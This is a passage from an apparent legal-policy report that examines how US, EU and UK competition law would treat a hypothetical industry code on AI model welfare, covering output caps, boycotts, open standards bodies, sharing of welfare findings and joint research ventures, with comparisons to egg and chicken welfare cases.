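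Deleting clause 8 would therefore still leave some risk of exclusion. If the signatories publish a list of compliant developers and large business customers buy only from companies on it, the list could have some of the same effect as the boycott. The signatories should let any developer join on the same terms, and should not urge customers to avoid those that don't join.

### Where the comparison fails

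Egg producers could measure some of the effects of better treatment, such as changes in mortality, disease and eggs laid per hen. Healthier hens may produce more eggs for customers to buy, so the welfare benefit could also count as a benefit to competition. Signatories to an AI welfare standard have no accepted measure of whether a model fares well, and no comparable evidence that kinder treatment makes a model more useful. American jurors also did not have to put a price on the hens' welfare itself, unlike the Dutch competition authority, which did so when it reviewed an agreement on chickens.

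The egg buyers could win without denying that hens suffer, because they argued that the producers' concern for hens was a cover for raising prices. Plaintiffs who challenged the example code could make the same accusation and also dispute whether AI systems have any welfare to protect.

Several states also regulate how producers house hens, and California's cage-free law goes further than the trade group's cage rules did. These laws make it easier to believe that a producer adopted a welfare rule for its stated purpose, though they do not authorize competitors to make private agreements. Developers cannot point to an equivalent body of law for AI systems.

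Developers have a weaker financial motive than egg producers in one respect. Demand for eggs is inelastic, so producers can increase their total revenue by selling less. Under the earlier assumptions about chatbots, the cap would reduce the market's revenue by 5.5%, because 45 million subscribers would pay $21 instead of 50 million paying $20. But the signatories would still profit from the cap, because they would save the cost of serving the customers they lost.

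Cal-Maine argued that the companies the jury found to be conspirators had only 15.5% of the market, too little to restrain trade. Rose Acre put their share at 20.4%. The Justice Department replied that buyers could prove harm directly, and that any calculation of market share should include every company that restricted its supply because of the program. Even if a court accepted Cal-Maine's argument, four AI developers with 80% of subscribers could not use it.

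## Meeting EU and UK competition rules

Article 101 lets companies defend an agreement by showing that customers gain at least as much from it as they lose. Customers' concern for animals can count towards the gain, so an authority in Europe may have to put a monetary value on animals' welfare, unlike in the egg cases. A joint AI welfare standard could therefore get fuller consideration in Europe than in the United States, though the cap in clause 6 would probably still fail.

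### How Article 101 works

Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between EU countries and that restrict competition by "object or effect". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) explain how the Commission applies this rule to agreements between competitors. An agreement restricts competition by object if it is so harmful by nature that its effects on the market don't need to be measured. For any other agreement, the Commission compares the market with what it would have been without the agreement, and looks for an appreciable negative effect on price, output, quality, variety or innovation.

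An output cap usually restricts competition by object. In *Competition Authority v BIDS* (2008), Ireland's ten main beef processors planned to cut the industry's capacity by a quarter because it had too many plants. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the plan restricted competition by object even if the processors only wanted to rescue their industry from a crisis. Clause 6 would cut the market's output by 10%, and the signatories' concern for their models probably wouldn't prevent a court from finding that it also restricts competition by object.

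Under the American per se rule, the case would end there. In Europe the companies can still rely on Article 101(3) if they prove four things:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, so that buyers in the affected market are on the whole no worse off.
- Each restriction is indispensable to the benefit.
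- The companies still compete over a substantial part of the products.

If any of the four conditions is not met, the agreement is void, and the Commission can fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

### Restrictions that serve a legitimate aim

The Court of Justice has sometimes allowed a restriction without asking whether customers gain from it. *Wouters* (2002) concerned a Dutch bar rule that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The Court accepted that the rule limited competition, but held that it did not infringe Article 101 because the bar could reasonably think it necessary for lawyers' independence. The Court applied the same reasoning in *Meca-Medina* (2006), where two long-distance swimmers banned for doping challenged the anti-doping rules. Under this reasoning, a restriction must be inherent in pursuing a legitimate aim and proportionate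 to that aim.

This route would suit the signatories because they would not have to put a money value on the models' interests. But the Court narrowed it in a dispute over the Super League, a competition that leading football clubs planned outside the existing European tournaments. FIFA and UEFA, which govern world and European football, required new competitions to get their approval and could punish clubs that played without it. *European Super League Company and the (New) Law of European Football* reports that Advocate General Rantos, who advised the Court, thought the rules restricted competition only by effect and served legitimate aims such as solidarity between clubs.

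The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21 European Superleague Company* (2023). As the Blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law explains, the Court held that the rules restricted competition by object, because nothing ensured that FIFA and UEFA would use their power in a transparent, objective and proportionate way. It also held that the *Wouters* reasoning does not apply to restrictions by object, which can be exempted only under Article 101(3). The signatories therefore probably cannot use *Wouters* to defend the cap, the release halt or the refusal to deal. They could still try it for clause 5, the ban on acted distress, but the bar and the sports bodies were regulating a profession and a sport, and four companies that sell chatbots would find it harder to present themselves as regulators.

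### Does AI welfare count as sustainability?

The Commission's guidelines have a chapter on agreements between competitors that pursue a sustainability objective, which it calls sustainability agreements. The chapter lists animal welfare as one such objective and mentions standards that give animals more space and better living conditions. Colangelo (2024) reads the chapter as a cautious restatement of the Commission's traditional position that includes some broader kinds of benefit.

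The argument for including AI welfare is that the list of objectives is open, beginning with "includes, but is not limited to" and ending with "etc." The list even includes animal welfare, which fits awkwardly with the general definition of meeting present needs without harming future generations. However, the EU treaties recognize animals as sentient beings and contain no similar recognition of software. When companies argue that an agreement does not restrict competition by object because it pursues such an objective, the Commission also expects that pursuit not to be uncertain. Developers cannot easily meet that standard while researchers disagree about whether any model has welfare.

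A sustainability objective does not take an agreement outside Article 101, and the four conditions of Article 101(3) apply whatever the objective is. For the signatories, the benefit of the sustainability label would be access to a "soft safe harbour" for sustainability standards. An agreement that meets all of the safe harbour's six conditions is unlikely to restrict competition appreciably, though the Commission can still intervene.

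| Condition | How the example code compares |
|---|---|
| All interested competitors can take part in a transparent drafting process | Fails if the four signatories wrote it alone |
| Firms that stay out have no obligation to comply, directly or indirectly | Clause 8 fails |
| Participants may go further than the standard | Clauses 1 and 4 pass if they set only minimums |
| Participants exchange no sensitive information that the standard does not need | Clause 2 fails if it covers unreleased models |
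| Firms can adopt the standard later, on non-discriminatory terms | Depends on the terms for new signatories |
| Either price does not rise and quality does not fall significantly, or the participants have at most 20% of any affected market | The signatories have 80%, so they have to show little effect on price and quality |

Clause 6 cannot qualify for the safe harbor, because the Commission does not treat an agreement that limits participants' output as a sustainability standard. Clause 3 may not need the safe harbor, because the Commission sees no problem with agreements about companies' internal conduct, such as a promise to stop using disposable plastic in their offices. Storing the weights of a retired model is arguably similar, since it does not change what customers can buy.

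A standard that falls outside the safe harbor is not automatically illegal. In one of the Commission's hypothetical examples, firms with 85% of EU clothing sales agree to buy only from producers that pay minimum wages. Estimates of the effect on clothing prices range from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 0.8%, so the Commission finds no appreciable harm. The signatories could use estimates of a similarly small price effect to defend clause 4, which lets models leave abusive conversations. The guidelines also support replacing the cap with a label, because even a label that covers much of the market is unlikely to restrict competition if participants can also sell products without it.

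The Commission would object to other terms whatever their purpose. Competitors restrict competition by object when they agree on how to pass the cost of a standard on to customers, so a joint welfare charge of $1 a month would fail. An agreement to directly pressure outside firms to stop selling products that don't comply would also fail. So would an agreement to develop technology no further than the law requires, for which the Commission cites its fines on carmakers over exhaust cleaning.

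### Whose benefits count

The Commission says consumers can benefit from a sustainability agreement in three ways. They may get a better product, such as vegetables that taste better because of organic fertilizer. They may value what their purchase does for others, as when they choose a washing liquid because it pollutes less. Or they may share in a benefit to society. For instance, drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air.

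A shared benefit counts only to the extent that its recipients are also the product's customers. The Commission gives the example of clothing made from cotton grown with less water and fertilizer. The improvement happens where the cotton grows, but the buyers live elsewhere, so the benefit counts only if they would pay more for such clothes. AI models, like the land around the cotton fields, are not customers. If they suffer less, the reduction has no value of its own under Article 101(3), and the signatories have to show what subscribers would pay for it.

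### The Chicken of Tomorrow

The best-known attempt to measure such a benefit comes from the Netherlands. In 2013, supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors agreed on a minimum standard called the Chicken of Tomorrow. Birds would live for 45 days instead of 40, with 19 to a square metre instead of 21. They would also have longer nights, and grain or straw bales to keep them occupied. Supermarkets sold 95% of the country's chicken meat and planned to stop selling ordinary chicken.

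Economists at the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) and a research institute at Tilburg University estimated what customers would gain and lose. *Economische effecten van 'Kip van Morgen'* (Mulder, Zomer and colleagues, 2014) describes a survey of 1,603 households. Respondents read about how farmers keep chickens, then answered 15 questions. Each question offered a choice between two kinds of chicken, which differed in price and six other respects, or no chicken.

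From the answers the economists estimated how strongly each feature affected people's choices. Dividing a feature's effect by the effect of a one-euro price rise gives its value in euros. An extra day of life was worth €0.023 per 500 grams of breast fillet, and one bird fewer per square metre was worth €0.112. The Chicken of Tomorrow offered five more days and two fewer birds:

(5 × €0.023) + (2 × €0.112) ≈ €0.34 per 500 grams, or €0.68 per kilo

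The economists added €0.14 per kilo for lower emissions of ammonia and fine dust, bringing the total to €0.82. They calculated the €0.14 by multiplying the avoided pollution by standard estimates of its cost per kilo of pollutant. That amount did not come from the survey, although many accounts describe the whole €0.82 as willingness to pay.

The cost was 22.2 cents per kilo of live chicken. Fillet makes up only 16% of a bird's weight, so the cost came to €1.46 per kilo of fillet after an adjustment for the supermarkets' market share. This calculation assumes that the entire cost is recovered from fillet, with none from legs or wings, and that customers would pay all of it. On these figures, customers would lose a net €0.64 per kilo of fillet.

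ACM announced the result in January 2015 in *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition*. It thought that removing ordinary chicken from the shelves went too far. It also doubted that the supermarkets needed an agreement, because they were already selling more welfare-labelled chicken.

### How critics answered

Wolters Kluwer's *Valuing Sustainability?* disputed the second reason. Supermarkets had been selling organic and similar chicken to customers who cared less about price, but most customers bought the cheapest kind. If one chain alone had stopped selling the cheapest kind, it could still have lost many of them. The article also warned that such surveys favor well-known causes. Dutch shoppers knew a good deal about poultry farming, but a worthwhile agreement on a less familiar problem might fail because customers had never heard of the problem.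 AI welfare is much less familiar than chicken welfare.

*Animal welfare, consumer welfare, and competition law* (Bos, van den Belt and Feindt, 2018) reports other objections. Some lawyers argued that the €1.46 reflected what supermarkets would pay their suppliers, not a shop price. They also thought ACM should have considered the *Wouters* line of cases. Philosophers made the more basic criticism that it is a mistake to express an animal's value as a sum shoppers would pay. This applies equally to AI, but Bos and colleagues found that it had little effect on competition authorities.

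People may also say they want things as citizens that they won't pay for as shoppers. NL Times' *Survey* (2015) reports that 65% of Dutch people supported the agreements in a poll commissioned by an environmental group.

The survey may have exaggerated how much people valued animal welfare. Respondents valued free-range chicken with one star under the Better Life label, an animal protection society's scheme, at €11.99 a kilo more than ordinary chicken, yet shops charged only about €3 more for it. If people really valued it that highly, most of them would presumably have been buying it already, though ACM concluded instead that retailers were missing an opportunity. Mulder and colleagues replied that any exaggeration would affect every kind of chicken in the same way, so the differences between them were reliable. Bartels, Inderst and Wentzien (2024), in *Estimation of (Consumer) Sustainability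 Benefits from Horizontal Agreements*, compared the survey's estimates with records of what households bought. Developers who sell a welfare-labelled service could make the same comparison with their own sales.

Later events mostly supported ACM. By July 2017 every Dutch supermarket chain had its own brand that followed the Chicken of Tomorrow concept. In 2020, ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable* reported that nearly all the chicken on sale exceeded the standard the industry had once planned. Competition may not be the only reason, though. According to Bos and colleagues, the abandoned agreement had given the chains a shared concept to copy, and the campaign group Wakker Dier had been shaming those that sold cheap chicken. ACM itself has told the Dutch agriculture minister that measures to boost demand will probably not be enough to make farming sustainable,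 and suggested that farmers might also need agreements on higher standards or stricter legal minimums.

Policy has moved somewhat in the critics' direction. The Dutch economics minister drafted a rule to guide ACM on sustainability agreements, and in 2020 ACM published its own guidelines, which allow restrictions that are necessary and whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks. After the Commission published its 2023 guidelines, ACM announced plans to align its guidance with them, according to Stibbe's *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements*. EU farm law now goes further and excludes some sustainability agreements from Article 101. Mondaq's *New EU Antitrust Guidelines for Food Agri Sustainability Agreements* lists animal health and welfare among the permitted aims, but at least one party has to be an agricultural producer.

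The Chicken of Tomorrow might still have failed under these rules. Its participants had far more than 20% of the market, and €1.46 was about 18% of the normal price of roughly €8 a kilo. The Commission also still requires that customers in the affected market be no worse off.

### Applying the Dutch method to the cap

Suppose a survey finds that subscribers would pay an average of $0.40 a month for the cap in clause 6. If outside firms do not expand, the cap raises the price by $1, so remaining subscribers are $0.60 worse off on average and the clause fails.

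The cap costs customers about $47.5 million a month, including the losses of those who give up the service, while the benefit to the 45 million who stay is $18 million. To break even, those 45 million would have to value the cap at an average of about $1.06 a month each. They don't all have to value it that highly, because the Commission looks at the overall effect on consumers. If one in four would pay $5 and the others nothing, the average would be $1.25, and the cap would pass this part of the test even though three quarters of subscribers would be worse off.

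The wording of the survey could easily decide the result. Dutch respondents read about conditions on farms, and experts could tell the economists that more than half of ordinary chickens had moderate to severe trouble walking. There is no comparable fact about AI models to give subscribers. People who read that models may suffer would probably offer to pay more than people who read Suleyman's case against model welfare. A fair survey would have to present both views, and might well produce a low figure.

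One Dutch result does help the signatories. Respondents would pay €0.75 more per 500 grams for a kind of chicken if many other people also bought it. The economists thought this might reflect a social dilemma, in which a shopper sees little point in being the only one to pay for animal welfare. The Commission accepts that surveys should take account of what people expect others to do, so the signatories could ask subscribers what they would pay if every large developer adopted the rule.

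Even a high figure would not show that the cap was indispensable. The Commission would ask why a label was not enough, as it does whenever companies agree not to sell outside a standard. Its guidelines give a hypothetical example in which washing machine makers with almost the whole market agree to stop selling their least efficient models. The agreement passes this test. Advertising had failed to change what people bought, and the average buyer recovers the extra €40 to €70 that a more efficient machine costs through lower bills within two years. Chatbot subscribers would never get their $1 back, so the signatories would have to rely entirely on subscribers' concern for the models. They would also need evidence that they had tried a label and it had failed.

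### The United Kingdom

Like EU law, the UK's Competition Act 1998 prohibits agreements that restrict competition by object or effect, and exempts those that meet four conditions much like those in Article 101(3). The difference is in the guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the Act.

The CMA's *Guidance on environmental sustainability agreements* (2023), known as the Green Agreements Guidance, covers only the environment. Sidley's *UK Competition and Markets Authority Publishes Green Agreements Guidance* (2023) notes that it excludes working conditions, for example, whereas the EU guidelines include animal welfare. The law firm Freshfields draws the same contrast and adds that the CMA gives its most generous treatment to climate agreements and declined to extend it to biodiversity, despite many requests. Given that refusal, the CMA seems unlikely to extend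 the treatment to agreements on AI welfare.

A welfare standard can still be legal in Britain, but the signatories would have to rely on the statute and the CMA's general guidance on agreements between competitors. A common assessment method or a promise to store weights should pass, because neither is likely to affect what customers pay or can buy.

### Writing one standard for several jurisdictions

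Competition law generally applies where an agreement affects customers, wherever the companies signed it. A clause that binds the signatories worldwide therefore has to satisfy the strictest law that applies to it. The simplest solution is a global agreement limited to the three low-risk clauses, on common assessment, storing weights and letting models leave abusive conversations. Any stricter rule could go in a separate regional agreement, drafted so that the global one stays in force if a court strikes the regional rule down.

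Some clauses would work better than others if they applied only in Europe. Developers could show a notice that a companion app's distress is simulated to European users alone. A cap that applied only in Europe would be much less useful, because a developer could use the freed computers to serve customers elsewhere, and its models might run as much as before.

Evidence gathered for a European defense could also be used against the developers in the United States. To rely on Article 101(3), they would have to estimate how much the agreement raises prices and argue that subscribers value the rule at more than that increase. An American plaintiff could use the same estimate to calculate damages and ask the court to disregard the value to subscribers. Lawyers in both places should therefore review the plan for any study of willingness to pay before the developers commission it.

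Developers can ask the Commission for informal guidance on new questions about sustainability agreements, such as whether the definition covers AI welfare. A favorable reply would not bind an American court. Encouragement from a European government would not make the agreement legal either, although a law requiring the conduct might.

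## Writing, adopting and enforcing the standard through an open body

The European safe harbor for sustainability standards requires an open drafting process. American judges also consider who wrote a standard, who voted on it and how the industry enforces it. Four developers can therefore reduce the antitrust risk of their code's milder clauses by handing the code to an open standards body. Doing so would not protect the cap in clause 6, because a fair procedure does not legalize an agreement that is illegal per se.

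### Why courts tolerate standards, and when they stop

In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court said that agreeing on a product standard implicitly means agreeing not to make, distribute or buy certain products. But most lower courts apply the rule of reason to standards, because a safety standard based on expert judgment and an unbiased procedure can help competition. *Standards-Development Organizations*, a chapter in a legal handbook, cites appeals court decisions that credit standards with reducing what buyers spend on finding and comparing products.

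Judges are much less tolerant of exclusion when the excluded firm's rivals control the decision. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), a heater maker sued the American Gas Association, which tested gas burners and awarded a seal of approval. The maker alleged that its competitors influenced the tests. According to the Court, it had submitted its burner twice without success, and gas companies in the association refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The Court held that the complaint stated a valid claim, but the allegations were still unproven.

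*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows how badly a conflict of interest within a standards body can harm a competitor. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel, after a time delay, when the water ran low. In 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market. A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He and the subcommittee's chairman drafted a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code. The chairman then wrote the society's reply, which in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage customers from buying the product.

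Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value. The U.S. Supreme Court held the society liable, even if the two men had not acted for its benefit, because customers trusted a letter sent in its name. Neither its nonprofit status nor the advisory nature of its code protected it. A welfare board could likewise owe treble damages for a letter one committee member wrote on its letterhead.

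*Allied Tube* concerned the tubing that carries electrical wires through buildings. Almost all of it was steel until Indian Head introduced a plastic version and asked the National Fire Protection Association to add it to the electrical code. Steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no, and paid more than $100,000 for their fees and expenses. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told them where to sit and how to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted no, it would have passed by 390 to 164 without them.

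The association's board rejected an appeal on the ground that the steel group had circumvented the rules but had not broken them. A jury found that Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of the steel tubing, had subverted the process, and it awarded Indian Head $3.8 million before trebling. It did so even though it also found that Allied Tube had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. Sincere concern for AI welfare is therefore unlikely to protect developers who pack a vote.

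Allied Tube argued that its conduct was protected lobbying because many state and local governments adopt the code as law. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because the company had taken part in a private body's decision instead of trying to persuade an independent body. An association's rules cannot make its members' conduct lawful if the rules lack adequate safeguards.

Procedural safeguards also have limits. The buying cooperative in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* expelled a member without explanation, notice or a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the lack of a hearing could not turn a lawful expulsion into a per se violation, and that no procedure could save an expulsion that was already a per se violation. Good procedure is most useful to developers when their clause is judged under the rule of reason, because it helps them show that the clause rests on evidence.

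### From membership to review

The steps below follow the order in which a welfare standards body would take them. The specific periods are suggestions.

| Step | What the body should do | How it goes wrong | How that shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Admit any developer, customer, researcher or interest group on the same terms | Founders set terms that outsiders cannot meet | Rejected applications, or fees only large firms can afford |
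| Balance | Keep each type of member well short of a majority | Supposedly independent members depend on the signatories | Undisclosed grants or consulting contracts |
| Notice and comment | Publish drafts for 60 days and answer objections | Signatories settle the text beforehand | A draft that matches an earlier private memo |
| Technical reasons | Publish the evidence for every threshold | Members choose a threshold to suit their own products | All the signatories pass and a rival narrowly fails |
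| Voting | Give each corporate group one vote, and close membership six months before a vote | One side packs the meeting | A rush of new members whose fees a competitor paid |
| Appeals | Let a panel with no stake in the result overturn an unfair decision | The original decision-makers hear the appeal | The same names on both decisions |
| Review dates | End each rule after a year unless members renew it | An outdated test shuts out better products | New research that nobody put on an agenda |
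| Counsel | Have an antitrust lawyer approve agendas, attend meetings and stop talk of prices or release plans | The discussion continues over dinner | Messages arranging side meetings |

Balance is the hardest requirement to define. NSS Labs, which tested security software, sued a testing-standards body and its members, including Symantec, alleging a group boycott. The defendants argued that a 2004 statute protects standards bodies from per se liability. Contreras (2019) recounts that the Justice Department intervened to oppose dismissal of the per se claims because the facts were in dispute. Baron and Larouche (2019) thought the department read the statute's balance requirement too narrowly, and noted that little precedent existed on its meaning.

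Clause 1 requires a common method for assessing models. If the signatories agreed to work only with evaluators who used that method, a research group that used a different one could make a claim similar to the one in the lawsuit.

Suppose the body has 20 votes, with four each for large developers, smaller and open-weight developers, customers, welfare researchers and public-interest groups. (Open-weight developers publish their models' weights so that others can run them.) A rule needs a two-thirds majority, or 14 votes. With four votes, the four signatories would need ten more to pass a rule and three more to block one. The power to block matters because Allied Tube's lawyer conceded that the company would have lost its claim to immunity if steel interests could have vetoed changes to the code.

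No member of the body could speak for the models with authority. Welfare researchers come closest, but some have worked for developers, as Eleos did when it helped assess Claude Mythos. Researchers who have done such work should disclose it and take no part in deciding how a rule applies to a competing developer's model. Otherwise the body would risk repeating the mistake in *Hydrolevel*, where a man helped write a question about a standard and then answered it himself.

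Appeals need the same separation. When Hydrolevel complained about the reply, the matter went back to the subcommittee that had issued the reply. The McDonnell & Miller vice president, who by then chaired the subcommittee, reported its recommendation to stand by the reply's main point.

Earlier review dates would have helped the plastic manufacturer. The fire protection association revised its code every three years, approving plastic tubing for buildings of fewer than three stories in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987. A welfare test could become outdated much faster, because a new model may respond to it quite differently.

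An open procedure has a drawback for people who want strong welfare rules. Companies that share Suleyman's view could join and vote for a rule against training models to express feelings. The founders could not exclude them for holding that view without destroying the balance that protects the body in court.

### Labels, performance rules and prohibitions

The body must also decide how binding each rule should be. Clause 5, on products that act out distress, could take three forms. A label would tell users that an app's distress is simulated. A voluntary performance rule would set a result, such as users being able to cancel a subscription without emotional pressure, and let each developer decide whether and how to achieve it. A binding prohibition would commit every member not to sell such an app.

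The antitrust risk rises in that order because customers lose more choice at each stage. A label gives them information and leaves every product on sale. Under a performance rule, some products may change or disappear, but a developer can still sell something different if customers want it. A prohibition removes that possibility, and the members need inspections and penalties to enforce it. In a footnote to *Allied Tube*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that joint efforts to enforce a private standard face more rigorous scrutiny than just agreeing on one.

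A performance rule also allows for new technology. An electrical code that set a limit on toxic fumes in a fire would have given plastic manufacturers a chance to prove their product safe. The earlier redraft of clause 4 gives developers the same freedom.

A label can still exclude firms. The engineers' boiler code was only advisory, but a company whose product didn't meet it was at a great disadvantage. The law firm Epstein Becker Green says that firms unable to meet a standard may lose business, though this alone doesn't make the standard illegal. The signatories would be in a stronger position if any developer could take the test and an independent assessor awarded the label.

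### Which welfare findings the signatories can exchange

Clause 2 requires the signatories to exchange the results of their welfare assessments. Such an exchange can harm competition even if it doesn't mention prices. For example, if a developer learns from a test report that its rival's next model will not be ready until spring, it has less reason to hurry its own.

ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, identifies three factors that determine how sensitive information is: whether it is strategic or routine, how old it is, and whether it reveals an individual company's position. Applied to welfare findings, they suggest these limits:

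| Information | What a competitor could learn | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and scoring methods | How to run a better assessment | Publish |
| Results for a released model | Little about future plans | Publish |
| A training technique that seems to cause distress | Possibly how a rival trains its models | Publish the finding without the training details |
| Results for an unreleased model | That the model exists, and how close it is to launch | Send only to an independent recipient until release |
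| Dates of planned assessments | Likely launch dates | Keep with the independent recipient |
| Number of models running, or hours run | Computing capacity | Do not exchange |
| Cost of a welfare measure per subscriber | Costs, and perhaps future prices | Do not exchange |

American enforcers had a safety zone for exchanges of health care data until they withdrew it in 2023, and companies in other industries also used it as a guide. A third party had to manage the collection, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each statistic had to combine data from at least five participants, with none accounting for more than 25% of it, and it had to be impossible to work out any participant's data from the result. These conditions are still a useful starting point for designing an exchange.

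The four signatories would fail the five-participant condition, and an average of their results might reveal an individual developer's result. Suppose the body publishes only that the four developers' models showed signs of distress in an average of 2% of test conversations. If three developers have published results of 1%, 1.5% and 2% in their system cards, anyone can calculate that the fourth's was 3.5%.

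A three-month delay can also be too short. If a developer tests a model four months before launch, the delay will end while the model is still secret. The independent recipient should therefore hold the result until the developer releases the model.

The recipient must also be careful about what it sends back. The Justice Department sued RealPage over software that used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents. ICLE (2026), a law and economics think tank, explains that the proposed settlement would still allow recommendations based on a landlord's own data or on public data. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the federal appeals court that covers California upheld the dismissal of a case about hotel pricing software that did not pool the hotels' confidential data. A welfare board that collected every signatory's capacity figures and then told each how many models to run would be closer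 to RealPage than to the hotel software.

Sharing technical findings is easier to defend. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said in a policy statement that exchanges of technical data about cyberattacks were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. ICLE argues that such data does not help companies coordinate prices or divide markets. A better method for detecting distress in AI systems would not help them do so either, although the 2014 statement did not cover AI welfare.

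### How the Frontier Model Forum handles exchanges

The closest working example is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed in 2023. Its executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members, the four founders plus Amazon and Meta (Meserole, 2026).

In March 2025, all the members signed an agreement to share information about AI risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the nonprofit had spent the previous year working out the scope with the companies' experts and lawyers. Sharing is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out three categories:

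- Vulnerabilities, such as inputs that get around a model's safeguards.
- Threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or gain access to it without permission.
- Capabilities of concern, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards) and improved safety protocols. But Felstead found very few public details of how the exchange works, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether it excludes commercial plans.

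By April 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had begun using the Frontier Model Forum, of which they are members, to detect companies that copy a model by training on its outputs, but they were unsure how much they could lawfully share, according to a Bloomberg report that ICLE describes. A month later, the Forum called for clearer frameworks and protections for responsible sharing (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

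Most welfare findings fall outside the three categories. A jailbreak that works by appearing to distress the model would count as a vulnerability, but a report that a model seems unhappy in ordinary use probably would not. The signatories and their lawyers should therefore write a separate list of permitted subjects before any exchange begins. The exchange should also be voluntary, as it is in the Frontier Model Forum, so that developers can withhold results that would reveal a launch.

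Limited membership is a weakness of this model. SpaceXAI was not among the six firms Meserole named. If only members received a better welfare test and business customers began to demand it, other firms would have reason to complain of exclusion. Publishing the test would solve this problem.

### Refusing to deal with firms that do not sign

Clause 8 commits the signatories to refuse to deal with firms that reject the code. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that the boycotts it usually condemns per se often cut a competitor off from a supply, facility or market it needs, frequently involve dominant companies, and generally lack a plausible argument that they make the market more efficient. A boycott need not have all three features for per se condemnation, but one under Clause 8 could, given the signatories' market share, their possible control of computing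 power, and their aim of protecting models rather than improving the service.

The antitrust risk depends on what the signatories withhold from uncertified firms. A standards body must be able to refuse certification, because a label given to every product would be useless to customers. An honest refusal is not a boycott merely because the rejected firm loses sales. The risk arises when competitors bias the test, or when companies that control an essential supply agree to deal only with certified firms, as the gas companies allegedly did in *Radiant Burners*.

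Computing power could play the same role as gas. A cloud company that decides on its own to rent computers only to developers with a welfare policy has made no agreement with a competitor. If several signatories agree to do so, a small developer without a policy may be unable to rent computers elsewhere. Suppose firms outside the code use the signatories' computers to serve 6 million of their 10 million subscribers, and earn $5 a month on each after costs. Losing all 6 million would reduce their profits by $30 million a month, or $360 million a year. Treble damages for one year would be $1.08 billion.

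Refusing a firm a research partnership usually carries less antitrust risk, because a joint project can have reasonable conditions. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a buying cooperative needs rules to function, including rules about what members must disclose. The signatories could exclude a firm from a shared laboratory if the firm contributed neither money nor data. They should still license the laboratory's test to that firm, especially if developers need the test to get the label.

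Open-weight developers could not sign the example code even if they wanted to. They cannot guarantee that a model will leave abusive conversations, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the feature. They also cannot count how many copies are running, so they could not comply with the cap. Under clause 8, signatories would be boycotting these firms for their business model, whatever the developers' attitude to AI welfare. The standard could avoid this by judging a model as its developer releases it, with the conversation-ending feature switched on, and by holding each developer responsible only for the copies it runs itself.

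For small firms, the obstacle is more likely to be cost. If a welfare assessment costs $2 million a year, a signatory with 10 million subscribers pays 20 cents per subscriber, while one with 100,000 pays $20, a month's revenue. The body could narrow this gap by charging fees in proportion to revenue and offering a free version of the test that a small team can run.

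## Using the protections US law already offers

An open drafting process helps developers defend a welfare standard in court, but it does not reduce what they owe if they lose. Some federal protections do, and others let developers find out in advance whether an enforcer objects. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives AI developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. For AI welfare, the existing protections suit joint research well and labels fairly well, but they offer almost no protection for the cap in clause 6.

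### Joint research ventures

The most useful protection is the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (NCRPA), which extended a 1984 law on joint research to joint production. Under the Act, courts must judge a covered venture by the rule of reason, whether or not the companies notify the government. If they do notify it and later lose a lawsuit, they pay only actual damages, plus interest and the plaintiff's legal costs, instead of treble damages. This limit also applies when a state sues on behalf of its residents and when anyone sues under a state antitrust law.

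A covered venture can carry out research, test techniques, make a product, or collect and exchange research information. The definition includes the "experimental production and testing of models, prototypes, equipment, materials, and processes". A shared laboratory that tests language models for signs of distress seems to fit, though Congress was presumably thinking of physical models. The laboratory could also test unreleased models, which OpenAI and Anthropic left out of their 2025 exercise. According to a March 2026 analysis in Lawfare, joint work on such models may face greater antitrust uncertainty.

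Congress excluded eight kinds of conduct from the definition of a joint venture. The table combines two of them, both about exchanging information.

| Excluded conduct | Effect on the example code |
|---|---|
| Exchanging information about costs, sales, prices, marketing or production that the venture does not reasonably need | Clause 2 cannot extend to launch dates or computing capacity |
| Restricting how a member markets, distributes or provides a product or service | Clauses 5 and 7 fall outside the NCRPA, and so does clause 4 for chatbots on sale |
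| Restricting a member's production outside the venture | Clause 6 falls outside |
| Restricting a member's other research, or sales of things developed elsewhere, unless this protects the venture's confidential information | The laboratory cannot stop a signatory from running its own tests |
| Dividing a market | Signatories cannot share out customers |
| Using existing facilities for joint production, unless to make something new | None, because the signatories make nothing together |
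| Requiring or restricting any other activity without a reasonable need | Clause 8 falls outside, and probably clause 3 unless the laboratory needs the stored models |

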